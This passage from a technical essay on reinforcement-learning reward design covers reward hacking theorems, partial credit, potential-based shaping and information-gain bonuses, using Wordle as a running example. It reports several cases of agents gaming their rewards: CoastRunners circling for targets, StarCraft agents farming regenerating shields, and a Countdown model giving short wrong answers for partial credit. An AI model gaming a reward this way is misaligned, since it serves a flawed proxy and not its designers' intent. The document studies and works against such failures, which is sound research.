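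The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before learning anything from the environment. Iterative reward design breaks this assumption, because the designer watches a trained agent and learns which outcomes it can attain. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after finding it, but they think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They leave open whether continual revision can avert catastrophe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates one form of revision by using people's preferences to correct the proxy.

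### Staying close to a known policy

A less demanding standard compares the trained agent with a *reference policy*, such as an existing way of doing the task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

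This definition allows many disagreements between the proxy and true rewards that unhackability rules out. If the "before" row of the two-room table is the reference policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.89 over that policy's visits. An agent that stops at the "after" row has hacked the reward, because its true reward of 1.8 is below the reference policy's 1.9. An agent that goes on to the proxy's best policy earns a true reward of 3, so it hasn't hacked the reward, even though the two rewards still rank some policies in opposite orders.

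Correlation also puts a limit on the damage. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure the gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how far the agent's visits have moved from the reference policy's. To compute it, take the change in the share of visits to each pair of situation and action, square it, divide by the old share and add up the results. The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute. For the robot that always cleans the kitchen, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.88 per step, and the actual gain is 1.1.

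The guarantee weakens as the agent moves away from the reference policy. If the agent does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and no guarantee remains. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore favour penalising changes in the states the agent visits, whereas the common penalty compares only the probabilities of its actions. Staying close to the reference policy is a drawback for long-range strategy, because designers often use reinforcement learning to find plans that nobody has tried. A chess program kept close to known play would be safer to train on a flawed reward but less likely to discover a new opening.

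### What changes in a longer task

The unhackability theorem does not depend on the length of the task. The two-room robot faces the same choice at every step, and nothing it does affects its later options, yet its proxy is hackable. Length does affect how much true return an exploit can lose. If a proxy is off by at most 0.01 per step, a policy with a higher proxy return can be worse in true return by at most 0.02 times the number of steps. This limit is 0.1 in a five-move game and 2 in a hundred-move game. If winning earns a reward of 1, small errors could therefore outweigh the result in the longer game.

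*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact formula for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent plans with a wrong model of how the environment behaves. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities after any action, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the disagreement the designer will tolerate. The model and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

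$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1 and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 101 steps, about nine times as far, the designer must cut the error by a factor of 100, to 0.01%.

In Wang and Huang's model, the number of tools matters rather than the number of steps, so a long task with one tool is no worse than a short one. Length may matter more in Marklund and colleagues' argument if an outcome is a complete record of what happened, because each extra step multiplies the possible records and probably makes any one of them harder to bring about. But their formula has no term for length, and a goal that depends only on the final result doesn't need more groups as the record gets longer.

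Episode length affects the correlation bound through the states the agent visits. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from the reference policy at each step, it will depart at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes, and a single early departure can lead to states the reference policy never reaches.

### An exploit that exists may never matter

The main objection to the unhackability theorem is that it proves exploits exist, not that they are large or that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Their definition counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even pairs that training would never reach. For example, a robot could in principle earn more true return by solving climate change than by washing dishes, but a dishwashing reward would rank washing dishes higher. No realistic training run would move the robot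 from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it, or ignoring disagreements that reduce true return by less than some threshold.

The two-room proxy shows how harmless an exploit can be. Its reward never exceeds the true reward, and both have a maximum of 3. Training may lower the true reward along the way, but an agent that ends within 0.1 of the best proxy reward must also be within 0.1 of the best true reward.

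Agents also do not always find the more damaging exploits. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and co-workers in which agents hacked the proxy in five of nine settings. In some training runs on Wordle, hacking did not emerge. Whether it emerges depends on the learning algorithm, the environment and the amount of training, none of which the unhackability theorem restricts.

A reward that was safe with a weaker learner may fail with a stronger one, so past good behaviour gives limited reassurance. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will reach. They mention a simulated running robot that, with better optimisation, learned a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. They recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying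 it.

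## Partial credit: paying for progress before the outcome is known

An agent can learn from an outcome reward only if some of its attempts turn out better than others. This is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt an *advantage*, which compares its reward R with the rewards of the whole group:

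$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

An agent that succeeds with probability p fails all G attempts in a group with probability (1 − p)^G. With a 1% success rate and a group of eight, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains language models on long computing tasks, gives a figure of 66% for a 5% success rate, and doubling the group to 16 attempts still leaves 44% of groups without a success. A group with a single success is only slightly better, because all the failures get the same negative advantage whether the agent nearly finished or never got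 started.

AlphaZero learned from an outcome reward alone because it played against itself, so nearly every decisive game gave it both a win and a loss to learn from. An agent repairing a database has no opponent at its own level. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers usually respond by creating signals for individual steps. *Partial credit* is reward for intermediate progress, given before the outcome is known. Adding it to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

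### Paying for coloured tiles

In Wordle, coloured tiles are the obvious sign of progress. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a win and, on every guess that doesn't win, 0.2 for each green tile and 0.1 for each yellow one. In the earlier example, the agent has two guesses left and eight candidate words, all ending in IGHT.

A wrong candidate has four letters in the right place, so it earns 0.8. An agent that guesses one candidate after another misses with its first guess 7/8 of the time and with both guesses 6/8 of the time. Its average tile credit is

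$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{6}{8}\times 0.8 = 1.3$$

FILMS earns 0.4 if the secret is FIGHT, 0.3 if it is LIGHT, MIGHT or SIGHT, and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.2625. The agent then misses with its last guess 3/8 of the time, which adds 0.3 to the average. FERNS, the best opening, earns even less credit by the same calculation.

| Opening | Chance of winning | Average tile credit | Total if a win pays 1 | Total if a win pays 2.5 |
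|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate | 25% | 1.30 | 1.55 | 1.93 |
| FILMS | 62.5% | 0.56 | 1.19 | 2.13 |
| FERNS | 75% | 0.28 | 1.03 | 2.15 |

When a win pays 1, the reward ranks the three openings in exactly the wrong order. FILMS overtakes the candidates only if a win pays W with

$$0.5625 + 0.625W > 1.3 + 0.25W, \quad\text{so}\quad W > 1.97$$

and FERNS overtakes FILMS only above 2.3. To find these thresholds, the designer needs the winning chances of each opening, which the agent was supposed to discover.

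A reward of 10 for a win would avoid the calculation and correct the ranking in this position. But it does nothing in a GRPO group where every attempt loses, which is the kind of group partial credit was supposed to help with. Making the tile credit tiny does not help either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same small number leaves the advantages practically unchanged. In a losing game, two wrong candidates earn 1.6, while FILMS and a wrong candidate earn 1.0. A group of losing games will therefore push the agent towards guessing candidates, however small the tile credit is. Hu and colleagues note the same cancellation, and cite work in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed when the shaping reward was poorly aligned with the task.

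Tile credit is misleading here because it measures how closely a guess resembles the answer, while the agent's chance of winning depends on how many words the colours rule out. In this case, guessing a wrong candidate rules out only that word.

### Earning the same credit again

Tile credit also gives the agent a reason to postpone winning. Suppose it knows that the answer is NIGHT and has all six guesses left. Guessing NIGHT immediately earns 1, but guessing LIGHT, MIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT and TIGHT first earns 0.8 each time, for a total of 5 after the final win. Discounting does little to prevent this, because earning 0.8 now and winning on the next guess is worth more than winning now for any discount factor above 0.2.

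Averaging the reward over the guesses removes this incentive. If a win is worth 1, an immediate win averages 1, a win after one wrong guess averages 0.9, and a win after five averages 0.83. Every delay lowers the average because a wrong guess always gets a smaller reward than a win. But averaging still favors the wrong opening, since guessing candidates averages 0.84 and starting with FILMS averages 0.59.

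The designer could give tile credit only for the last guess of the game. If the agent always ends with a candidate, every loss in the eight-word position scores 0.8 and every win scores 1, so the openings are ranked correctly. However, all losing games then get the same reward, so the agent again learns nothing from a group without a win.

The project *deep woRdLe* trains agents on Wordle under several reward functions, including one based on the number of *new* green and yellow letters. Under this reward, if earlier guesses have already revealed the last four letters, an agent no longer gets credit for guessing LIGHT when the answer is NIGHT. The reward also ranks the three openings correctly, because a wrong candidate reveals no new coloured letter, while FILMS and FERNS sometimes do. However, it still gives no credit for grey letters, even though they also rule out words.

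Agents in larger games have found similar ways to collect partial credit without finishing the task, a behaviour known as *sub-goal farming*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create a set of battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. The agents learned to spare enemies whose shields grew back, wait for the shields to recover and shoot again.

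In the game CoastRunners, the boat that circled instead of racing had found a similar source of reward in a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the fault lay in the combination of reward and environment. The same reward for hitting targets might have been harmless on a course without a lagoon.

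The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers risk rewarding partial progress. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. They would probably have learned almost nothing without the score, but it gave them little incentive to descend further.

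### Shaping that cancels out

The StarCraft agents could farm shields because they gained reward when a shield went down and lost none when it came back. A designer can close this loophole by charging for lost progress at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a score for every situation, and adds a shaping reward for each move from a situation s to the next situation s′:

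$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In StarCraft, the potential could be the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains 10 reward for shooting away 10 shield points and loses 10 when they regenerate, so repeating the cycle earns no net reward.

The proof that this *potential-based shaping* is safe takes only a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

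$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount. They cancel, as the sections of a telescope slide into one another, and leave

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the starting situation, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. This preserves the whole ranking of policies, so a potential-shaped reward and the original are unhackable in the sense defined earlier.

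In Wordle, the potential can be the tile credit of the latest guess, starting from zero. The first wrong candidate earns 0.8. If the next guess is another wrong candidate and the game goes on, it earns nothing, because the potential stays at 0.8. When the game ends, the agent loses the 0.8. In the eight-word position, guessing candidates then has an average return of 0.25 and guessing FILMS has one of 0.625, the same as without tile credit.

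The final potential must be zero, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer of a chess agent uses the value of the agent's extra pieces as the potential and forgets to set it to zero when the game ends. An agent that is a queen ahead but gets checkmated then keeps the credit for the queen. If that credit exceeds the reward for winning, the agent will learn to collect pieces at the expense of its king's safety.

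The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states that any change to the reward that isn't potential-based, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other forms of partial credit can work well in a particular game, as rewarding new letters does in the eight-word position, but the designer has to check them in that game.

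### The best potential contains the strategy

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may not find that policy any faster. For example, a potential that gives every situation the same score, apart from zero at the end, leaves the best policy unchanged but does almost nothing to help the agent find it.

Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several of these algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial estimates come from the potential. The potential is therefore the designer's first guess at the value of each situation, and it can reduce or add to what the agent has to learn, depending on how accurate it is.

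The best possible guess is the *optimal value function* V*, which gives the return from each situation under the best policy. With Φ = V*, the expected immediate reward for an action, including shaping, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s)$$

This reward is zero for a best action and negative for every other action. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because it can play perfectly by maximising the next reward.

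The eight-word position has an optimal value of 0.75, the chance of winning with FERNS. After FERNS, the expected value is still 0.75, so the shaping reward averages zero. The shaping reward averages 0.625 − 0.75 = −0.125 for FILMS and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for guessing a candidate, where the 0.25 includes the chance of an immediate win. The agent learns on its first guess how much each opening lowers its chance of winning. But to calculate these numbers, the designer had to find the best last guess after every opening and every pattern of colours. This takes a few minutes for eight words, but nobody can do it for chess.

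A rough potential can still help designers. A chess player can usefully tell a beginner that a queen is worth more than a pawn, even without knowing the best move. A program can also estimate values from recorded games, as researchers have done for the strategy game Freeciv. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from completed sub-goals. These approaches help only as far as the score tracks the real chance of success.

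In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that such scores tend to fail on the most ambitious tasks, because a distant goal usually requires stepping stones that often look nothing like it. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but the people who developed them were working on problems such as radio. Someone who had funded only inventions that resembled a computer would have passed over vacuum tubes. Stanley and Lehman conclude that measuring progress by closeness to an ambitious goal can steer a search away from the steps it needs.

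In one experiment, simulated robots had to get through a maze where the direct route towards the exit led into a dead end. A search that favoured robots ending closer to the exit usually got stuck in the dead end, while one that ignored the exit and favoured robots ending up somewhere new usually solved the maze.

Potential-based shaping doesn't remove this difficulty. If the designer uses closeness to the exit as the potential, the best route through the maze remains the best policy. But early in training, an agent will earn reward for walking into the dead end and lose reward for walking out, so it may take a very long time to learn that the detour is better. FILMS is a small example of the same problem, since it looks less like the answer than any of the eight candidates do.

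The optimal value function is an exception to this argument, because it would have rated vacuum tubes highly and would rate every step of the detour correctly. Stanley and Lehman's case depends on their claim that nobody knows these values in advance when a goal is ambitious enough, and they accept that people can plan towards more modest goals. Their alternative, a search for novelty, may produce many interesting things but never the one a designer with a specific task wanted.

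### How much partial credit has helped

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests several degrees of partial credit on travel planning. Language models receive a request, use six tools to search for flights, hotels and restaurants, and write an itinerary. The test environment, TravelPlanner, checks the itinerary for common sense and for hard constraints such as the budget. An itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

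The experiment used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All of them first learned to imitate 1,198 successful examples, which averaged 9.2 tool calls. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO on about 1,000 new requests under one of four rewards:

- The sparse reward paid only for complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward also paid for passing all the checks in either category.
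- The dense reward further added the share of checks passed in each category.
- The curriculum began with the dense reward and moved to the sparse one during training.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Model | Imitation only | Sparse | Semi-sparse | Dense | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
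| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that the largest does best with dense rewards, and that sparse rewards alone are insufficient. The first two conclusions fit the highest figure in each row, but the evidence for all three is thin. The sparse reward comes within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points of the best, and beats the dense reward on the smallest model. The main results have no error bars. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of a single success rate is about 1.5 points, and variation between training runs would add to that.

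The sparse reward probably did so well because the models had first learned by imitation. If every request were equally hard, a success rate of 6.9% would leave 56% of groups of eight attempts without a success, while a rate of 19.7% would leave 17%. Imitating successful examples had already provided much of the help that partial credit is meant to give. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion model only on hard requests, it reached 25.9% even with the curriculum, compared with 49.9% on a mixture of difficulties. Adding easier problems to the training data made a much bigger difference than any change of reward.

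Partial credit also affected the models' performance on other tasks. On seven sets of factual questions that allowed searches of Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning. Its average fell to 36.7% after training with the dense reward and 38.7% with the sparse one, but rose to 42.9% with the semi-sparse one. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall under the dense reward to overfitting to travel planning. Density alone can't explain the results, though, because the sparse reward also lowered the score, and the two smaller models improved under all four rewards.

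All four rewards depend only on the finished itinerary. Comparing them shows the effect of grading failures more finely, but not whether rewarding a good search early in the process would help.

A student course project on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, also graded failures. The baseline paid 1 for a correct equation and 0.1 for a valid equation with the wrong result. The alternative added a bonus for closeness:

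$$0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + |\text{result} - \text{target}|}$$

An equation that misses by 1 therefore earns 0.14. The student kept this reward far below 1 because the model had exploited earlier versions by giving short, incorrect answers to collect the intermediate reward. With the bonus, a half-billion-parameter model solved 50.4% of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 41.2% under the baseline. With 16 attempts per puzzle, it solved 62.0% at least once, compared with 63.6% under the baseline.

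The student's explanation is that the bonus made the model repeat nearly the same solution, so further attempts added little. Sample answers support this, but the measured randomness supports it less well, because the baseline model ended training with less randomness than the model trained with the bonus. Closeness to the target is also a doubtful sign of progress in Countdown, because an equation that misses by 1 may need a different combination of numbers. The project compared only one run of each kind, but the result suggests that partial credit can make an agent more reliable at problems it already solves sometimes without enabling it to solve new ones.

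Hu and colleagues rewarded progress during the task, and they handled unknown intermediate steps by starting from the solution. Their program first generates a correct final state, such as a clean database for a shop, along with the correct intermediate results. It then corrupts the data, and the agent has to repair it. After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the known answers and computes a potential between 0 and 1. Each stage counts only to the extent that the stages it depends on are correct, so a correct-looking total built on a faulty table gets no credit. The potential falls if the agent damages finished work.

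The reward for a whole attempt is 1 for passing, plus a quarter of the final potential:

$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out the condition that the potential must end at zero. That condition makes potential-based shaping safe, but it would also make the shaping rewards add the same constant to every attempt. A group of failures would then have equal total rewards again, and GRPO needs differences between those totals because it compares whole attempts.

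Hu and colleagues limit the damage by making any pass worth more than any failure. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so an agent never gains by giving up a guaranteed pass for partial progress. It can still gain by accepting a lower chance of passing. Suppose one policy passes 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, so its reward averages 0.375. Another passes 20% of the time and gets 90% of the way when it fails, so its reward averages 0.43. Training favours the second policy. Hu and colleagues prove that training can favour the policy with the lower pass rate only when the two rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

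Their measurements confirm that the potential distinguishes between failures. They ran two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 variants of the shop task, with eight attempts per version on each variant. All 192 attempts failed, so the outcome reward would have given the model nothing to learn from, but the potential varied within each of the 24 groups of eight. One attempt had completed the database and failed only because it ran out of room before submitting.

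The effect on final performance is much less certain, because Hu and colleagues compared rewards in detail only on a 9-billion-parameter model, with five attempts at each of 18 long tasks.

| Reward | Average graded score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | Computing time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 GPU-hours |
| Outcome and change in potential | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 GPU-hours |
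| Outcome and current potential at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 GPU-hours |

With 18 tasks, the difference between 6% and 11% is a single task. The full method also compared attempts turn by turn, and without that comparison the potential-based reward solved no more tasks than the outcome reward. The clearer benefit is that computing time fell by almost half. The outcome reward took longer because the researchers had to discard and replace many groups of identical failures.

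The scheme in the last row of the table rewards the agent for being in a good situation rather than for improving it, much like rewarding green tiles on every guess. Agents trained this way took longer over their attempts, and more of them ran out of space before submitting an answer.

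## Bonuses for gaining information

Instead of rewarding a guess for resembling the answer, as tile credit does, a designer can reward the agent for what the guess teaches it. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the agent gives each possible secret s a probability b(s), its entropy in bits is

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

For n equally likely words this comes to log₂ n, so the eight words ending in IGHT give 3 bits. That is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the word if each answer halves the list. The *expected information gain* of a guess a is the average fall in entropy once the agent has seen the colours o and updated its probabilities:

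$$\text{IG}(a) = H(b) - \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\,H(b_{a,o})$$

Guessing FILMS identifies the word half the time and otherwise leaves four words, or 2 bits of entropy. The average entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, so the gain is 2 bits. Guessing a candidate wins one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven words, so the gain is 3 − 7/8 × log₂ 7, or about 0.54 bits.

| Guess | Information gain | Chance of winning at once | Chance of winning with one more guess |
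|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate | 0.54 bits | 12.5% | 25% |
| FILMS | 2.00 bits | 0 | 62.5% |
| FERNS | 2.41 bits | 0 | 75% |

With two guesses left, a bonus for each bit ranks the three openings correctly, and the designer doesn't need to know their winning chances. The bonus also works when every attempt in a GRPO group loses. Guessing two wrong candidates gains 0.42 bits in total, while guessing FILMS and then a wrong candidate gains 1.42. In the same group, tile credit pushed the agent away from FILMS.

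### The last guess

Now suppose the agent has only one guess left and all eight words are still possible. FILMS still yields 2 bits, but it can't win, and the agent will have no chance to use what it learns. If a win pays W and each bit pays β, the agent guesses a candidate rather than FILMS only if

$$\tfrac{1}{8}W + 0.54\beta > 2\beta, \quad\text{so}\quad W > 11.7\beta$$

Beating FERNS as well requires a win reward, W, of 14.9 times the bonus per bit, β. The threshold differs between positions. For example, when FERNS has left LIGHT, MIGHT and TIGHT, FILMS would tell all three apart, and guessing one of the three on the last turn has a higher expected reward than guessing FILMS only if W is above 2β. With a smaller W, an agent that maximised its return would open with FERNS, guess FILMS next whenever it was still unsure, and lose three games in eight because it had no guesses left when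 it learned the answer.

A very large W would fix the best policy in all these positions, but it has no effect on a GRPO group without a win. In such a group, a last guess of FILMS gains at least 1 bit and a wrong candidate gains 0.19 bits, so training favours FILMS however large W is.

### Giving the bits back

The bonus can be made safe with the potential-based shaping of the previous section, applied to what the agent believes instead of where it is. Let the potential be β times the number of bits collected so far:

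$$\Phi(b) = \beta\,\big(H(b_0) - H(b)\big)$$

Without discounting, the change in this potential equals the bonus for the fall in entropy. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, also equate the two when the information is about how an environment works. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, prove that shaping over beliefs leaves the best policy unchanged.

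As before, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game, so the agent loses every bonus it earned for gaining information. On the last guess, if the agent has collected no bonuses yet, guessing FILMS earns no bonus and does not win, while guessing a candidate earns W/8. With two guesses left, FILMS earns 2β on average, but the agent loses it when the game ends. Every policy's bonuses sum to zero, so policies differ only in their chance of winning.

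Without the reset, the bonuses add up to β times the bits of information the agent has at the end, so the agent is rewarded for knowing the word even if it never plays it. However, the reset makes the totals for failed attempts equal again, which Hu and colleagues avoided by leaving it out. A trainer that uses GRPO with the reset therefore has to compare individual turns.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts many kinds of curiosity bonus to a potential-based form by setting the potential to zero at the last step. Lidayan and colleagues object that observations don't lose all their value when an episode ends. They are right when the agent can reuse what it learned, such as the layout of a maze that appears again in the next episode. The objection doesn't apply to knowledge that is only useful once, such as knowing that today's word in a word game is NIGHT.

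For that second case they prove a different guarantee. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the agent eventually runs out of new things to learn. After that, the bonus can distort its choice of policy only by an arbitrarily small amount. They tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. When the potential counted the distinct levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers and still settled on the right one. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls never ran out, and the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

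They found a similar contrast in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to roll back up one slope to gather speed for the other. Agents rewarded for their current distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential stopped the exploit but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training got the car to the goal sooner.

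### Cheaper substitutes

To calculate entropy in Wordle, a program has to keep the list of words that still fit. A bonus for every letter the agent hasn't tried before is much easier to write. But in the eight-word position, VODKA may contain five new letters, as many as FERNS and one more than FILMS. None of the eight words contains any of them, so VODKA yields no information. The designer could turn the count of letters into a potential and reset it, which would preserve the best policy, but the bonus would still be a poor guide during training. Designers normally let the agent keep the bonus, which can also change the best policy.

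White, Cohen and Tsung (2022), in *Reward and Exploration Strategies for Solving Wordle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report how such substitutes performed in their student project at Berkeley. On a version of the game with 100 words, they compared three rewards:

- The sparse reward gave 1 for a winning guess and −1 for any other.
- The letter reward gave 2 for each new green letter and 1 for each new yellow one, with a penalty for a wrong guess.
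- The elimination reward gave the share of the remaining words that the guess ruled out, plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a miss.

The agent did best with the elimination reward, winning about 40% of games after roughly 175,000 games of training. This reward is close to information gain, but shares of the list eliminated don't add up as bits do. Cutting eight words to one in a single guess earns 0.875, while halving the list three times earns 1.5, although both gain 3 bits. The penalty for each miss outweighs this incentive to eliminate words slowly. The reward still favors the wrong word on the last guess. With eight words left, a candidate earns −0.53 on average, while FILMS, which can't be the answer, earns −0.31.

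White and colleagues found that their agents often guessed words the colours had already ruled out. The incentive may have contributed, but the agents also had trouble working out which words were still possible. When the researchers gave the agent a list of those words, and first trained it to guess from the list, it won every game in the 100-word version and about 65% of games in the 500-word version.

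For the full game of 2,310 words, they counted the agent as successful once only one possible word was left, even if it never guessed that word. Its success rate reached about 97%, but random guessing reached 70% by the same standard. The students suggested letting a simple program play the last remaining word, which is sensible in Wordle because guessing the word is trivial once it is known. They also wrote a program that opened with AUDIO and then guessed any word that still fitted. It won 99.8% of real games without any learning.

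### The noisy television

In most environments, designers can't list the possible answers, so they reward *surprise*, measured by how badly the agent predicted its next observation. For a Wordle player with accurate beliefs, surprise and information coincide. The secret word determines the colours, so a guess whose colours are hard to predict also rules out many words.

Surprise and useful information differ when something in the environment is random. If a television next to the Wordle board showed a new random digit at every step, each digit would carry log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of surprise, more than the entire eight-word puzzle. The digits would provide no information about the secret word, but an agent with a surprise bonus might do best by watching them forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces this *noisy-television problem* to confusing uncertainty that more experience would reduce with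 randomness that it can't. Its remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions, which stops once there is nothing more to learn.

The harm done by a noisy television varies. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as a goal-directed agent did. Yet its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

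A bonus for improvement still rewards an agent for learning useless facts. If the television showed a repeating schedule of programmes, an agent could get better at predicting it without getting better at Wordle. Lidayan and colleagues distinguish information from its *value*, the increase in return that the best policy can get from having it. The television schedule and a last guess of FILMS both provide information with no value. A bonus equal to the value of information would avoid both mistakes, but calculating it requires knowing the best policy, which was also the problem with the ideal potential.

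### Looking only one step ahead

Information gain can also mislead a greedy agent, which always takes the most informative next step. Sometimes a useful step provides no information by itself, such as walking to the shelf where the map is. Unlike a greedy agent, one that maximises the sum of its bonuses can take that step for the sake of a later gain.

Heinonen and colleagues measured how much a greedy strategy slows a simulated insect searching for the source of a smell. The wind breaks the smell into patches, so the insect detects it only now and then and has to infer where the source is. Under the greedy strategy, *infotaxis*, the insect always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. From one starting point, it took on average 75.5 more steps than an insect that knew where the source was. With a near-optimal strategy, which the researchers calculated by planning many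 steps ahead, it took only 39.1 more. Changing the greedy rule to also take account of the distance to the source closed most of this gap, reducing the excess to 43.8 steps.

However, planning ahead relied on an accurate model. When the air was more turbulent than the insect assumed, infotaxis needed 174.5 extra steps, while the near-optimal strategy needed 349.1 and failed to find the source in 2.6% of searches. A designer who distrusts the model may reasonably prefer infotaxis, the greedy rule.

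A similar result holds for Wordle when the model is exact. According to White and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* started from a greedy policy that maximised information gain at each guess, then added a search over later guesses. The combination came close to optimal play and did substantially better than the greedy policy alone.

### Language models that ask and search

Since 2025, several groups have used information gain to train language models on tasks with many turns. They measure how much each turn raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which the trainer knows, rather than listing every possible answer.

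If a player's beliefs are accurate, the logarithm of this probability rises on average by the information gain. After FILMS, the probability of the true word half the time rises from 1/8 to 1, which is 3 bits, and otherwise rises to 1/4, which is 1 bit. The average is 2 bits, as before.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models on Twenty Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. If b_t is the probability the questioner gives to the secret word after question t, each question earns a bonus of

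$$\lambda\,\max\!\big(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\; 0\big)$$

on top of the reward for finding the word and some penalties. The table shows how often each model found words it hadn't trained on.

| Model | Imitation only | Outcome reward with GRPO | With the belief bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The models trained with the bonus also repeated fewer questions. The larger model applied the skill to other games. In a murder mystery with five suspects, it beat the outcome-trained model by 28.5 percentage points on the first attempt.

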